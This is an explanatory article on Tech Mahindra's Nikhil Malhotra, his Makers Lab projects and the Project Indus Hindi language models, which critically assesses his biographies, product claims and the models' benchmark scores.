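# Nikhil Malhotra, chief innovation officer of Tech Mahindra and head of its Makers Lab

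## Who is Nikhil Malhotra, and how did he reach his present post?

Nikhil Malhotra is the chief innovation officer of Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company. He founded Makers Lab, the company's research and development unit, which opened in Pune in August 2014. His best-known work is Project Indus, a programme Tech Mahindra began in 2023 to build language models for Hindi and its dialects. He also writes and lectures on artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

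Tech Mahindra sells consulting, software, engineering and back-office services to other companies. It is part of the Mahindra Group, a conglomerate that dates from 1945. It has about 150,000 staff in 90 countries and some 1,100 clients, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tech Mahindra*. In September 2026 it was India's fifth-largest IT services firm, according to Business Today's *How Tech Mahindra's Mohit Joshi turned around the company's performance* (2026). Its revenue was $1.693 billion in the quarter ending that month, according to Business Today's *Tech Mahindra shares surge 8% as Q2 margins beat estimates* (2026).

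Project Indus set out to build a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, more text. The Indian AI industry uses "Indic languages" for Indian languages in general, but linguists usually keep the term for the Indo-Aryan family, which includes Hindi but not Tamil. Sovereign AI means AI whose models, data and computers a country controls itself.

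### Education and early jobs

Most public information about Malhotra's career comes from him or his employer. Conference organisers tend to reprint the same few sentences about him, so agreement between biographies is weak evidence that they are accurate.

He holds a master's degree in computing from the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology (RMIT) in Australia, with a specialism in distributed computing, the study of how to divide a task among many machines on a network. Tech Mahindra's profile of him, *Nikhil Malhotra*, lists the degree without a year and mentions no first degree or doctorate. The company also calls him "an avid physicist", which seems to describe an interest, since the only degree in his biographies is the one in computing.

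Malhotra also taught at RMIT, according to *Nikhil Malhotra*, his entry in Thinkers360, an online directory of business speakers. A June 2020 note there traces his career from teaching "at premier institutes like RMIT" to IBM Global Services, IBM's services arm, and then to Tech Mahindra. The note doesn't give his subject or the years.

Malhotra started at IBM in 2006, focusing on computational analysis, and moved to Tech Mahindra in 2007, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, which interviewed him in 2020. IndiaAI is the only source that gives years for these jobs.

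His rank at IBM is less certain. The only source for it, the Institute of Product Leadership's *Nikhil Malhotra*, lists him as a technical lead there, but puts his biography under the heading "Product Director at Mediaocean". Mediaocean makes advertising software and appears in none of his other biographies, so the heading probably belongs to a namesake. The rest of the text plainly describes the Tech Mahindra executive, and the IBM line may well be right, but it needs a better source.

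### Conflicts in the dates

A biography for a TEDx talk in February 2020, which Thinkers360 reproduces, conflicts with a start date of 2006 or 2007. It gives him 11 years at Tech Mahindra, which would mean he joined in 2008 or early 2009. An organiser may have reused an old text, since 11 years would have been correct in 2018 if he joined in 2007. But the same biography gives him over 20 years of total experience, while the one for his TEDx talk in November 2018 gives over 17, so somebody had revised at least that number.

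The totals for his years of experience raise a second problem. Technology Magazine (2022) credited him with more than 21 years, and Analytics India Magazine's *Nikhil Malhotra* (2024), a speaker page for its Cypher conference, with more than 23. Together with the earlier figures, these totals imply the following starting dates.

| Date of biography | Where it appears | Stated experience | Implied start |
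|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Thinkers360, for a TEDx talk | over 17 years | 2001 or earlier |
| February 2020 | Thinkers360, for a TEDx talk | over 20 years | 2000 or earlier |
| June 2020 | Thinkers360, for the IndiaAI interview | 15 years | about 2005 |
| December 2022 | Technology Magazine | 21+ years | 2001 or earlier |
| 2024 | Analytics India Magazine | 23+ years | 2001 or earlier |

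Four of the five figures imply that he started working around 2001, about five years before he joined IBM. Teaching in Melbourne could fill part of that gap, and so could an earlier job that his biographies leave out. The June 2020 figure of 15 years fits a 2006 start at IBM much better, but it explicitly includes his teaching, which would leave only about a year for teaching before IBM.

2007 is the likelier of the two dates for his arrival at Tech Mahindra. It comes from only one article, but that article is based on a conversation with him, and a calendar year stays correct when repeated later, unlike "the past 11 years". The first firm date in his career is August 2014, when the lab opened.

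### The United States and the request of 2014

Malhotra spent time in the United States before the lab opened, and his accounts of his return differ in emphasis. He told IndiaAI in 2020 that he was in the US in 2014 when "our CEO asked us to start an R&D division". The words "our CEO" suggest that he was already working for Tech Mahindra there. He called the year "critical" because India's economy was growing and AI systems were beginning to prove effective.

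Tech Mahindra's own account, *Happy 6th Birthday, Makers Lab*, starts a little later. By August 2014 Malhotra had returned from the US and was living in Delhi, and the company invited him to Pune, promising him an innovation lab to run.

In a third account, Malhotra takes more of the initiative himself. *Blue Skies Ahead*, his essay in a digest that Tech Mahindra (2021) compiled for a Wall Street Journal meeting of chief executives, begins with his decision to return to India. He had admired the American respect for the garage as a place to experiment, and he wanted to bring that approach home. India had long served as a "solution center to the world", he wrote, and he hoped to work on the problems themselves. He added that conditions were right for Tech Mahindra to invest more in research.

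These accounts are compatible if the request reached him in America, he moved back to Delhi, and the company then brought him to Pune. They differ over whose idea the lab was. Malhotra himself said in an interview that the chief executive made the request, when he could have taken the credit, so it is reasonable to accept that the company asked first.

### His titles

In November 2018 the TEDx organisers introduced Malhotra simply as the creator of Makers Lab. By February 2020 he was "global head of innovation", and he was still using a version of that title in June.

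He became chief innovation officer some time after that, probably between the middle of 2020 and the end of 2021. The earliest dated use of the title is on the 2021 essay. He also signed as chief innovation officer in the foreword to Tech Mahindra's *Makers Lab Case Study Compendium*, which draws lessons from the pandemic but has no clear date and could be slightly older than the essay. He had held the post for at least several months by the time of Brand Finance's *Tech Mahindra* (2022), an interview dated 1 June 2022.

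Malhotra described his job to Technology Magazine in December 2022, in a feature on Tech Mahindra's partnership with IBM, his former employer. Part of it was explaining to corporate clients what coming technologies would mean for them. The hardest part, he said, was turning the future into something people could "see, touch and feel". He called this the innovator's conundrum, the question of whether somebody who talks about the future is talking sense.

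ET Edge's speaker page *Nikhil Malhotra* later listed him under a longer title, "Chief Innovation Officer & Global Head of AI and Emerging Technologies". The page credits him with more than 23 years of experience, which suggests it dates from around 2024. Analytics Insight's *Building Sovereign Systems, Responsible AI Teams, & Leading IndiaAI's Next Wave*, a 2025 interview about sovereign AI and company strategy, gives him almost the same title.

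The older title stayed in use alongside the newer one. Entrepreneur India's *Nikhil Malhotra*, a 2024 conference biography, lists him only as "Global Head of Makers Lab", as does the byline of Malhotra (2025), an October article in *Decoding & Demystifying the Quantum World*. Most likely, he holds both posts, and editors choose between them or reuse an old biography.

The most recent dated version of his title, which Tech Mahindra gave in June 2026, is "Chief Innovation Officer & Global Head – AI". It no longer includes "Emerging technologies", but the company still describes him as leading its research in quantum computing as well as AI, so his role may not have narrowed.

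### The World Economic Forum fellowship

Many biographies from 2022 onwards describe Malhotra as an AI Fellow of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. The Forum's own author page for him does the same, and adds that he works on responsible AI and the ethics of quantum computing. This is good evidence that he held the role, but the page's description gives no dates, and he or his employer probably supplied it, since the wording closely matches his other biographies.

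In *Quantum Computing Governance*, the outline of one of its projects, the World Economic Forum invites organisations to nominate one of their own people as a fellow, who then plays "an integral role" in the work. Malhotra may have become a Forum fellow this way, rather than by winning an academic competition. Tech Mahindra calls itself a strategic partner of the Forum and lists the project's report among the results of the partnership.

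That report, the World Economic Forum's *Quantum Computing Governance Principles* (2022), is the most substantial work connected with the fellowship. Malhotra is one of its 16 lead authors, alongside researchers from IBM, the Australian science agency CSIRO and several universities. Its author list identifies him as chief innovation officer of Tech Mahindra and does not mention a fellowship.

The World Economic Forum published the report on 19 January 2022 as a first set of principles for the responsible design and use of quantum computers. It covers nine themes, and its recommendations are mostly broad. They include moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, teaching the basics of quantum computing in secondary schools, and finding a way to measure how much energy the machines use. The report does not record who wrote which part, so Malhotra's contribution is unknown.

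His author page also lists three articles for the Forum's website. One is about supercomputers, AI and the metaverse, and another is about company projects that could serve as a model for future crises.

It is unclear when the fellowship began and ended. His Thinkers360 biography, whose latest entries date from June 2020, does not mention it, but Technology Magazine did at the end of 2022. Conference pages still described it in the present tense in 2024. Tech Mahindra's 2026 profile omits it, perhaps because the term had ended.

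### Awards

According to Tech Mahindra, Malhotra won "Innovation Congress" awards as the most innovative leader in India in 2020, 2021 and 2023. Technology Magazine listed the first two in December 2022, and other versions of his biography from about 2024 include the third.

*Innovation, R&D*, Tech Mahindra's page about the lab, names the awarding body slightly more fully as the World Innovation Congress, and also claims the title of most innovative company for 2021. Neither the company nor the conference organisers who repeat the claim explain who runs the Congress, who sits on its jury or how many people compete. There is no particular reason to doubt that he received the awards, but without those details the title "most innovative leader in India" tells a reader little about how he compares with other people in Indian technology.

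### The book

Malhotra's 154-page autobiography came out as an e-book on 18 November 2020. Its title in the shop listing, Notion Press' *Courage* (2020), is *Courage: The inside Story of an Innovators Breakthrough*, while his company biographies call it *Courage, the Journey of an Innovator*. In the description he promises an account of his early life, college and corporate career, and above all of the previous seven years, which include the founding of the lab.

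Tech Mahindra, Entrepreneur India and *Nikhil Malhotra*, an Analytics India Magazine page for another of its conferences, all call the book a best-seller in nearly identical words. None of these biographies supports the claim with a sales figure or a place on any list, and the shop listing has neither. Notion Press is best known as a self-publishing service, although the listing does not give the terms on which it published this book.

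## What is Makers Lab, and what has it made under him?

Makers Lab does research for Tech Mahindra, builds prototypes for its clients and develops some products of its own. C. P. Gurnani, then chief executive, described its founding on Tech Mahindra's website in August 2020, for the lab's sixth anniversary. By his account, Malhotra came to Pune hoping for one of the best-equipped labs in the country. His hosts gave him a large, unused kitchen floor in a corner of the campus, and he asked when they could start.

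Gurnani wanted the lab to work with universities and other businesses as well as Tech Mahindra's own staff. He thought getting the rest of the company to adopt what the lab produced was at least as important as the technology itself.

By 2020 the lab had ten locations around the world. Tech Mahindra now puts the number at "10+", so it has probably not grown much since. Some sites are joint labs with clients, where staff work on the client's problems. The company gives no headcount or budget for the lab.

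Much of the client work consists of small, specific jobs. A British broadcaster with a learning website for schoolchildren wanted software to write multiple-choice questions from its study guides. The hardest part was producing wrong answers plausible enough to make a pupil think, according to Tech Mahindra's *Makers Lab Compendium* (2023). For Husqvarna, the Swedish maker of garden machinery, the lab built a phone app that overlays directions on a camera view of a park. Tech Mahindra's account ends with a successful demonstration, so the app may never have reached the public.

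The lab's own products seem to bring in little money. One of them, Vetturino, is a device that reads more than 160 measurements from a vehicle, such as engine temperature, and sends them to a monitoring service. In 2021 Tech Mahindra estimated that Vetturino would earn $1 million in three years, and the whole company now takes in that much in less than two hours. The lab probably helps Tech Mahindra more by showing clients what new technology can do.

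### A bicycle, a chatbot and a robot

In its first experiment, the lab tried to make a child's bicycle stand up by itself. The team took the bicycle apart, added sensors and tried to control its centre of gravity. After three months they heard that Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, had made self-balancing robots, and they dropped the project. Malhotra told Brand Finance that the team needed three months to "figure out" the control problem, which suggests that the bicycle did balance. The lab kept it on display in Pune, and Malhotra likes to call such failures "feedbacks".

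Entellio, a platform for building chatbots, was the lab's first piece of intellectual property. The team had studied existing chatbot software and decided most of it was poorly designed. According to Tech Mahindra's manual, Entellio works with intents, which are what users want, such as booking leave, and entities, which are details the software needs, such as the date. Machine learning helps it recognise both in ordinary sentences. When Entellio cannot answer, it can pass the conversation to a human agent.

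Tech Mahindra tried the software on its own staff first. By May 2017, Business Standard reported, employees were asking an Entellio chatbot questions about personnel policy that a back-office team had taken up to four hours to answer. The company was also running experiments with a few clients.

By September 2021 the lab had worked for a German carmaker, a British council and a Thai telecoms company. For the carmaker, it loaded the same list of common questions into Entellio and several rival products, and judged Entellio the most suitable. It reported that 70% of Entellio's answers were accurate, but did not explain how it had counted. The council received five chatbots, for departments such as IT and finance, because its staff were failing to handle 35% of incoming calls. The company reported a saving of more than £180,000 there, but this was a projection.

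Entellio is the lab's clearest example of a finished product, though there is little evidence about how good it is. Tech Mahindra still offers it, according to its *Enterprise Intelligence I/O (Entellio)*, and customers can run it on their own computers or in the cloud.

Much less information is available about Saarthi, a healthcare robot. The only available description is in the announcement of Malhotra's TEDx talk in November 2018, which Thinkers360 reproduces. It credits him with a major part in the robot's creation and claims that it could help "millions, maybe even billions of people". It does not explain what the robot did for patients or name a hospital that used it. Saarthi is also missing from the lab's current list of products, so it was most likely a prototype.

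### The search for a COVID-19 drug

The lab's pandemic work began with forecasts of how the disease would spread in different cities. Malhotra's team used SEIR models, which divide a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and calculate how many move from one group to the next over time. The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of infection, which changed with every lockdown and new variant. Malhotra gave Brand Finance no figures for how accurate the lab's forecasts were.

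The lab also looked for existing drugs that might work against the virus. It used molecular docking, in which software estimates how tightly a drug would bind to a viral protein. A drug that binds in the right place may stop the protein from working. Approved drugs are a sensible place to start because doctors already know their side effects. In May 2020 the lab announced that it had used this method to test 19 approved compounds and antiviral drugs against the virus's main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. Tech Mahindra called this "just the first step" in a statement that Business Insider reported.

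Two Hyderabad companies then joined the work. INDRAS designs drugs by computer, and ReaGene tests them in the laboratory. The partners set out to stop the virus from entering lung cells, according to the University of Hyderabad, whose incubator housed ReaGene. The virus enters a cell after its spike protein attaches to ACE2, a protein on the cell's surface, so they wanted a drug that would block this attachment.

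By the end of April 2021 they had used computer models to narrow 8,000 approved drugs to ten. Laboratory tests cut the ten to three, and a test on a 3D lung model left one, Malhotra explained in India Med Today's *Makers Lab is the research and development arm of Tech Mahindra*. He would not name the drug until the patent process was complete, and said it needed more animal studies. He expected a trial to start in three or four months and thought a year and a half was "a safe time to assume" for developing the drug, according to OrissaPOST.

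It is unclear which drug he meant, because the partners soon put forward two. One was homoharringtonine, a leukaemia drug. *In silico and in vitro Demonstration of Homoharrintonine’s Antagonism of RBD-ACE2 Binding* (Saxena, Meher and colleagues, 2021) reported promising results for it. Malhotra is one of the paper's nine authors. It is a preprint, posted on 3 May 2021 without waiting for peer review. In the experiments, the drug interfered with the attachment of the spike protein to ACE2. It also reduced clotting and the sticking of white blood cells in a model of human lung vessels.

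By 1 July the candidate was ertugliflozin, a diabetes drug, as The Morung Express' *Anti-diabetic drug can be re-purposed as Covid treatment* reported. The University of Hyderabad described almost the same findings for it, including the test on the lung model, and said it came from the same list of 8,000 drugs. The university also reported that the partners had posted a preprint and filed patent applications in India and under the international patent treaty. The only preprint found with Malhotra's name on it is about homoharringtonine.

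The university said that tests in animals and humans were still to come, and Malhotra said in June 2022 that the partners were still testing their candidate. There is no sign that the project led to a trial of either drug, or that any patent office granted the patent. The closest evidence from patients comes from the DARE-19 trial, which tested dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug of the same class as ertugliflozin, in people hospitalized with COVID-19 and found no significant benefit.

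Tech Mahindra nevertheless lists the discovery of a "therapeutic molecule" among the lab's achievements, and Malhotra's 2024 biography from Analytics India Magazine repeats the claim. "Therapeutic" is too strong, because the partners had tested the drug only in the laboratory. Many compounds that block a virus in a dish fail in patients, often because a safe dose is too weak to block it in the body. The project did produce a plausible candidate, but the lab did only part of the computer screening. The university credits INDRAS with narrowing 8,000 drugs to ten, and Tech Mahindra with funding the project and helping to lead it.

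### Web code in Indian languages

BHAML, short for Bharat Markup Language, lets children write web pages in their own language. Web pages use HTML, which marks headings, paragraphs and links with tags. These tags come from English words, which is an obstacle for a child who cannot read English. Malhotra told Sharma in *Learning to code in the mother tongue* that he wanted students to code "in their own language, in their own way".

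A pupil types commands in a language such as Marathi, using the lab's free editor. The editor saves a BHAML file and a standard HTML file, which any browser can open, according to Mahindra's *Think Coding in Your Native Language* (2023). By May 2023 it worked in 11 Indian languages. HTML only describes a page, so BHAML can introduce children to code but does not teach programming logic. Malhotra said in 2022 that BHAML also covered JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but a year later Mahindra still listed JavaScript as a plan.

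The lab promoted BHAML with a month-long tour of schools that left Pune on 27 July 2021. Tech Mahindra's *BHAML Journey* says the tour covered more than 7,000 km and about 50 schools and other institutions, while Mahindra later gave 5,000 km and 33. Both count more than 50,000 students, but *BHAML Journey* says they "used" the tool, while the later account has them using it regularly by 2023. Since the number stayed the same, it probably counts everyone who tried BHAML around the time of the tour. BHAML is therefore a working product that children have used, but how many still use it is unknown.

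On 12 April 2022 the lab added the Meta Village, a digital copy of Pargaon, a village in Maharashtra. It built the copy on Roblox, an online platform where people play games made by other users. Children could enter a virtual classroom there to learn BHAML and the basics of computing, according to Tech Mahindra (2022). The lab hoped a game would hold their attention better than a lesson. But Roblox needs a fairly good device and an internet connection, and the lab's case study describes villages as having "very limited resources and technology". The company's 2023 account gives user numbers for BHAML but not for the Meta Village, and no later report of classes there has been found.

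The lab's virtual bank got further. The lab built it for a large state-owned bank in Mumbai, evidently Union Bank of India, which appears as "UBI" in the lab's list of awards. Visitors choose an avatar and walk around a lounge in their web browser to look at the bank's products, and customers can check their balance. Tech Mahindra reported in April 2023 that two phases were live and popular, but didn't say how many people had visited.

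### Apps for farmers

Malhotra told Brand Finance in 2022 about an app that let farmers manage loans and assets in 12 languages, with voice support. He seems to have described two apps as one, since the lab's 2021 case studies describe them separately.

The finance app, Darpan, worked in English, Hindi and Marathi. Farmers record farm and household income and spending separately, along with exchanges between the two, such as crops the family eats. The app produces a monthly report and a profit and loss statement, and tracks loans. This could help people who cannot tell whether their farm makes money because they pay farm and household expenses from the same funds. Tech Mahindra reported that a partner was distributing the app across 90,000 villages, but that figure doesn't show how many farmers used it.

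AtmanirbharKrishi ("self-sufficient farming") is a free app in 12 languages. The lab built it with the office of the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser, which launched it. The app collects information, including weather forecasts, groundwater levels, soil and crop data, and satellite measurements of vegetation, that farmers would otherwise have to seek from several government bodies. It can read text aloud and does not require farmers to enter any data. Tech Mahindra often mentions 140 million farmers in connection with the app, but that is its figure for all farmers in India. The company was still presenting the platform at a government AI summit in Delhi in February 2026.

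A related project, Panchang Intelligence, deserves more scepticism. It predicts daily rainfall from the Panchang, a traditional Indian almanac based on the positions of the planets. The lab compared its predictions with weather records from 1980 to 2020 for seven places in India and eight abroad, and reported "a very high level of accuracy" without giving a figure. High accuracy would not mean much on its own, because in a place with a regular monsoon, anyone who predicts rain in July and none in January will be right on most days. The lab would need to show that the almanac beats the seasonal average, but the case study mentions no such comparison. There is also no known way for the planets to determine whether it rains on a given day. In 2026 the company was still advertising the forecasts as far more reliable than modern short-term weather models.

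### Quantum computing and AI modelled on the brain

The lab began its quantum research in 2018 with a project on quantum-resistant cryptography for long-standing partners in Britain. It later moved on to quantum machine learning and algorithms for specific business problems. Malhotra said in 2022 that the lab's drug research had also begun to use quantum computing. Tech Mahindra has a team for this work and has published a white paper on supply chains, but it lists no quantum product among the lab's products.

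Malhotra's team also studies how the brain processes information, work he calls "AI++". The brain handles many things in parallel and reasons with apparent ease, and the researchers look for algorithms that could add some of that ability to existing vision and language systems. The company now also presents the work as a way to reduce the cost and energy use of training large models. It has not reported a test in which one of these methods beat a standard one.

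The lab's research on self-driving cars is at a similarly early stage. By 2020 Malhotra was working towards a "level 2" vehicle for India, which can steer and control its own speed while a human driver keeps watch. Two years later he said the research was mainly for the wider Mahindra Group, which makes cars, and that algorithms from other countries might need changes to work on Indian roads.

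## What did his team build in Project Indus, and how well does it work?

In June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke at an Economic Times event in India. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former Google vice-president, asked him whether India could build something like ChatGPT and where its start-ups should concentrate. According to Dixit (2023), in *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*, Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and that it was their job to try anyway. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

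Gurnani, then Tech Mahindra's chief executive, shared the answer on Twitter and added "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Altman replied that people had taken him out of context, because the question was about competing with OpenAI with $10 million. Gurnani wrote back "Point taken" (Dixit, 2023, *'Taken out of context'*). When Altman returned to India in February 2025, he still thought staying at the frontier was expensive, but he called training small models and reasoning models "doable", according to Storyboard18.

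Project Indus began that same June. Malhotra, who was working on BHAML, the lab's tool for writing web pages in Indian languages, took it on after talking to Gurnani. He told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that India had translation systems at the time but no foundation model of its own. His team had 14 people.

### What "from scratch" means

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of text the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens a little more likely.

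Training from scratch means starting this process with random parameters. Most small teams instead take a model that another organisation has trained and continue training it on their own text, which is called fine-tuning when the extra training is fairly short. This costs much less because the model already has a good deal of grammar and general knowledge, but the team also inherits the original developer's choices, including training data the team may never see.

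Malhotra wanted to build the first Indus model from scratch. He told Analytics India Magazine that most Indian models were built on Meta's Llama models or ran on other companies' services. He named only Indus and BharatGPT as Indian models built from the ground up. He later told Intel (2025) that the project was meant to prove that a big IT services company could build such a model without relying on ChatGPT or Llama.

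### The training text

The internet has plenty of Hindi text but much less in Hindi's dialects. The team therefore gathered text in three ways, according to the model card, the technical description that Makers Lab published with the model on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The team collected Hindi text from Wikipedia, large news sites, transcripts of the prime minister's radio programme and other web sources. It also machine-translated part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, into Hindi. The team tried three translation models and chose IndicTrans2, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat. The model card doesn't give the share of the data that was translated. That share matters because text translated from English keeps the subjects and phrasing of the original, and Tech Mahindra wanted a model "deeply rooted in Indian culture".

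Malhotra sent teams to Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and parts of Bihar to collect material in the dialects. They talked to professors and collected old books, which the lab scanned and turned into text. Tech Mahindra also asked its employees to contribute everyday sentences through a website. The fieldwork is probably the most original part of the project, since it produced digital text that other developers could not download.

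It is less clear how many dialects the model covers. The model card mentions 37, Malhotra told Intel there were more than 42, and Analytics India Magazine gave more than 49 for Hindi as a whole. But the card lists only Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and Dogri as supported languages. India's constitution recognises Maithili and Dogri as separate languages, so calling them dialects of Hindi is open to dispute.

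The team collected over 500 GB of raw text and kept about 200 GB. It removed web tags, stray characters and personal details such as phone numbers.

The team also built a filter for biased language. People labelled 70,000 to 80,000 sentences, which the team used to train a classifier, a program that sorts sentences into categories. Malhotra said in early 2024 that the classifier looked for nine types of bias, and Tech Mahindra now says ten. The company does not name them or give an error rate in its description of the filter. Such a filter can miss subtle prejudice and can delete harmless text about prejudice, such as a news report on caste discrimination. The model card still includes a warning that the model may produce harmful stereotypes.

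### The tokeniser and the computers

Before training, the team built its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It used byte pair encoding, which starts with very small units and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often. Common words eventually become single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces. The vocabulary has 32,300 tokens. If a character is missing from it, the tokeniser uses the bytes that computers use to store that character.

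Tokenisers made mainly for English tend to split Hindi words into many fragments, so the model needs more steps to read or write the same sentence than it would with a Hindi tokeniser.

The team trained the model on 48 NVIDIA A100 processors at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), an Indian government research organisation. Malhotra said this took at least four to five days. That is roughly 4,600 to 5,800 processor-hours, which would cost about $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Salaries, fieldwork and failed attempts would add much more, but the computing alone would have cost far less than the $10 million in Altman's clarification.

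After this main stage, the team fine-tuned the model on questions and instructions so that it could answer users. The card also describes a further stage, training the model to prefer answers that people rate highly, but only as a plan.

### From 539 million to 1.2 billion parameters

In early 2024, Malhotra described a model with 539 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of text. Tech Mahindra's *The Indus Project* gives the same figures for a version that employees were testing, with a public release planned for that February. In June 2024, the company launched a model about twice as large, trained on 22 billion tokens. Both models were much smaller than the goal of 7 billion parameters given in an early press report excerpted on the project page.

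Readers can check the released model's size from its design. It has 22 layers, which process the text one after another, and it represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. In a model that uses GPT-2's design, which OpenAI published in 2019, a layer of this width has about 12 × 2,048² parameters. Attention, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens, accounts for 4 × 2,048² of them, and the calculation that follows it accounts for the other 8 × 2,048².

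- The layers have 22 × 12 × 2,048² parameters, or about 1.107 billion.
- The vocabulary has 32,300 × 2,048 parameters, or about 0.066 billion.
- Together they make 1.173 billion, and smaller items, such as the numbers that mark each token's position, bring the total to about 1.175 billion.

This matches "indus_1.175B", the name in the original model file on Hugging Face. Tech Mahindra usually rounds the figure to 1.2 billion.

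The evidence that this model was trained from scratch is fairly good. It uses the GPT-2 design, but a design contains no trained parameters, so this is consistent with training from scratch. The vocabulary is the team's own, and the parameter count fits the stated design. The model's poor English is also indirect evidence, since a model adapted from Llama would normally keep some of Llama's English. One unresolved point is a remark in Analytics India Magazine that the team used "the Falcon structure". Falcon is a model family from Abu Dhabi, but the remark comes in a passage about data, and the model card mentions only GPT-2.

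### Test scores

Most of the scores on the model card are close to what somebody would get by guessing.

| Test | Language | Indus score (%) | Score from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | 23.12 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | English | 25.04 | 25 |
| Winogrande | English | 49.57 | 50 |
| ARC-Challenge | English | 22.70 | about 25 |
| ARC-Easy | Hindi | 36.15 | about 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | Hindi | 21.67 | about 25 |

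MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in Winogrande, it works out which of two things a sentence refers to. ARC has school science questions, with the harder ones in the Challenge set.

The English results say little about the model's Hindi, because they mainly confirm that it cannot do these tasks in English, which its makers did not design it for. On the Hindi version of ARC-Easy, the model scored 11 points above guessing, far too much to be luck. On the Hindi version of ARC-Challenge, it scored below 25%, and 24.74% under a second scoring method that adjusts for answer length. So the model seems to have learned some simple science or useful word associations in Hindi, but not enough for harder questions.

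The card also gives an average of 20.07 for the English tests, which is lower than any of the scores listed beside it. According to the original file, the average includes zeros on two more tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A zero is believable on GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic problems without multiple-choice answers. But even a random model would normally earn some credit on TruthfulQA, so that zero probably comes from a technical fault.

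Makers Lab calls the model's performance "competitive" on the same card. *The Indus Project*, a company paper Malhotra co-wrote, goes further, claiming "top benchmarking results" in its summary without naming a test or a rival model there. The published scores do not support either description.

One reasonable defence of the model is that it could fail multiple-choice tests and still write readable Hindi. Its card lists "multiple Q&A", which may mean multiple-choice questions, among the things it cannot do. But the lab has not published a test of how well the model writes Hindi or handles dialects, although preserving dialects was one of the main reasons for the project.

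### Independent tests and other Hindi models

The English scores are the closest thing to an independent test of Indus because they come from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran. Intel's *Project Indus Benchmarks LLM Performance in Hindi* describes a joint study with Tech Mahindra that measured the model's speed but not its accuracy. The study recorded how long users wait for the first token and how many tokens the model produces per second when several people use it at once.

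Speed is one of the model's better qualities. According to its model card, it generates more than 30 tokens a second on an Intel server processor, without the graphics processors that larger models usually need. That could make it cheap to run in a call centre or a rural kiosk, if its answers were good enough.

Other small models have done better on Hindi tests. Paramanu-Hindi, which has only 367 million parameters, scored 30.25% on a Hindi version of MMLU and 30.23% on a Hindi version of ARC after instruction training, according to its developers' paper, *Paramanu* (2024). In the same tests, NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Hindi model scored 41.64% and 31.93%. The comparison with Indus is rough, because these tests included no worked examples and the questions may differ. Still, Paramanu-Hindi is less than a third of the size of Indus, so size alone does not explain Indus's weak results.

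Indus is now far behind the best Indian models. Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, trained a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch on computers in India and reported a score of 90.6% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026). Sarvam's model is about 90 times as large as Indus and two years newer, so it was bound to be far ahead. It also shows that an Indian company could train a capable model from scratch, as Gurnani had hoped.

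Agarwal and Jain, who surveyed the models that the Indian government supports, list no results for Tech Mahindra's lab. They either missed the 2024 scores or left them out because the scores are for an earlier model. They ran no tests themselves, and they stress that missing scores do not prove a model is weak.

### Indus 2.0

For the next version, in October 2024, Tech Mahindra instead used NVIDIA's new Hindi model, Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B, and added its own fine-tuning data to improve accuracy. It was the first company to develop its own model from this Hindi model, according to Dhupar in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*, an article on NVIDIA's website.

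NVIDIA had made the Hindi model from a larger one with 15 billion parameters. It removed the less useful parts of the larger model (pruning) and trained the resulting smaller model to imitate the original (distillation). It then continued the training with equal amounts of Hindi and English text. Some of the Hindi text was synthetic, meaning it was generated by software.

Indus 2.0 is therefore almost certainly an adaptation of NVIDIA's model. In its announcement, Tech Mahindra mentions NVIDIA's software but not the Hindi model. The company calls Indus 2.0 "state-of-the-art" and names Bhojpuri, Dogri and Maithili among its dialects, but gives no parameter count or test score.

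The change made technical sense because NVIDIA's model already did much better on Hindi tests than the first Indus, and Tech Mahindra could focus on dialects and the needs of clients such as banks. But Malhotra could no longer claim the same independence from foreign models.

### Selection by the government

In September 2025 the Indian government chose Tech Mahindra as one of eight new developers for the IndiaAI Mission, its programme to fund computing power and Indian-built models. This brought the total to 12. Tech Mahindra was to build an 8-billion-parameter model for Hindi dialects and other Indic languages, with 1.06 crore rupees (about $120,000) in support, according to Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025).

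Some reports attributed a much larger project to Tech Mahindra. Open Source For You's *Tech Mahindra Builds 1-Trillion-Parameter Sovereign LLM* quotes its chief executive, Mohit Joshi, as saying that "we are partnering to develop" a model of that size. The trillion-parameter plan belongs to BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The government allotted BharatGen 988.6 crore rupees for it, more than 900 times Tech Mahindra's share. Tech Mahindra's page about the programme and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* both say the lab's model has 8 billion parameters. Joshi may have meant that his company would help BharatGen, but he did not name the partner.

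### The education model

Tech Mahindra launched the 8-billion-parameter model on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Elets News Network's *Tech Mahindra Launches Hindi-First Education LLM at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By then the company was presenting it as a model for schools that would explain physics and other subjects, first in Hindi and later in more languages. The company chose this size to balance quality against the cost of running the model in schools.

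Good teaching material is scarce in some of these languages, so the team generated half a billion tokens of synthetic text with NVIDIA's software. Tech Mahindra gave no test scores in its announcement.

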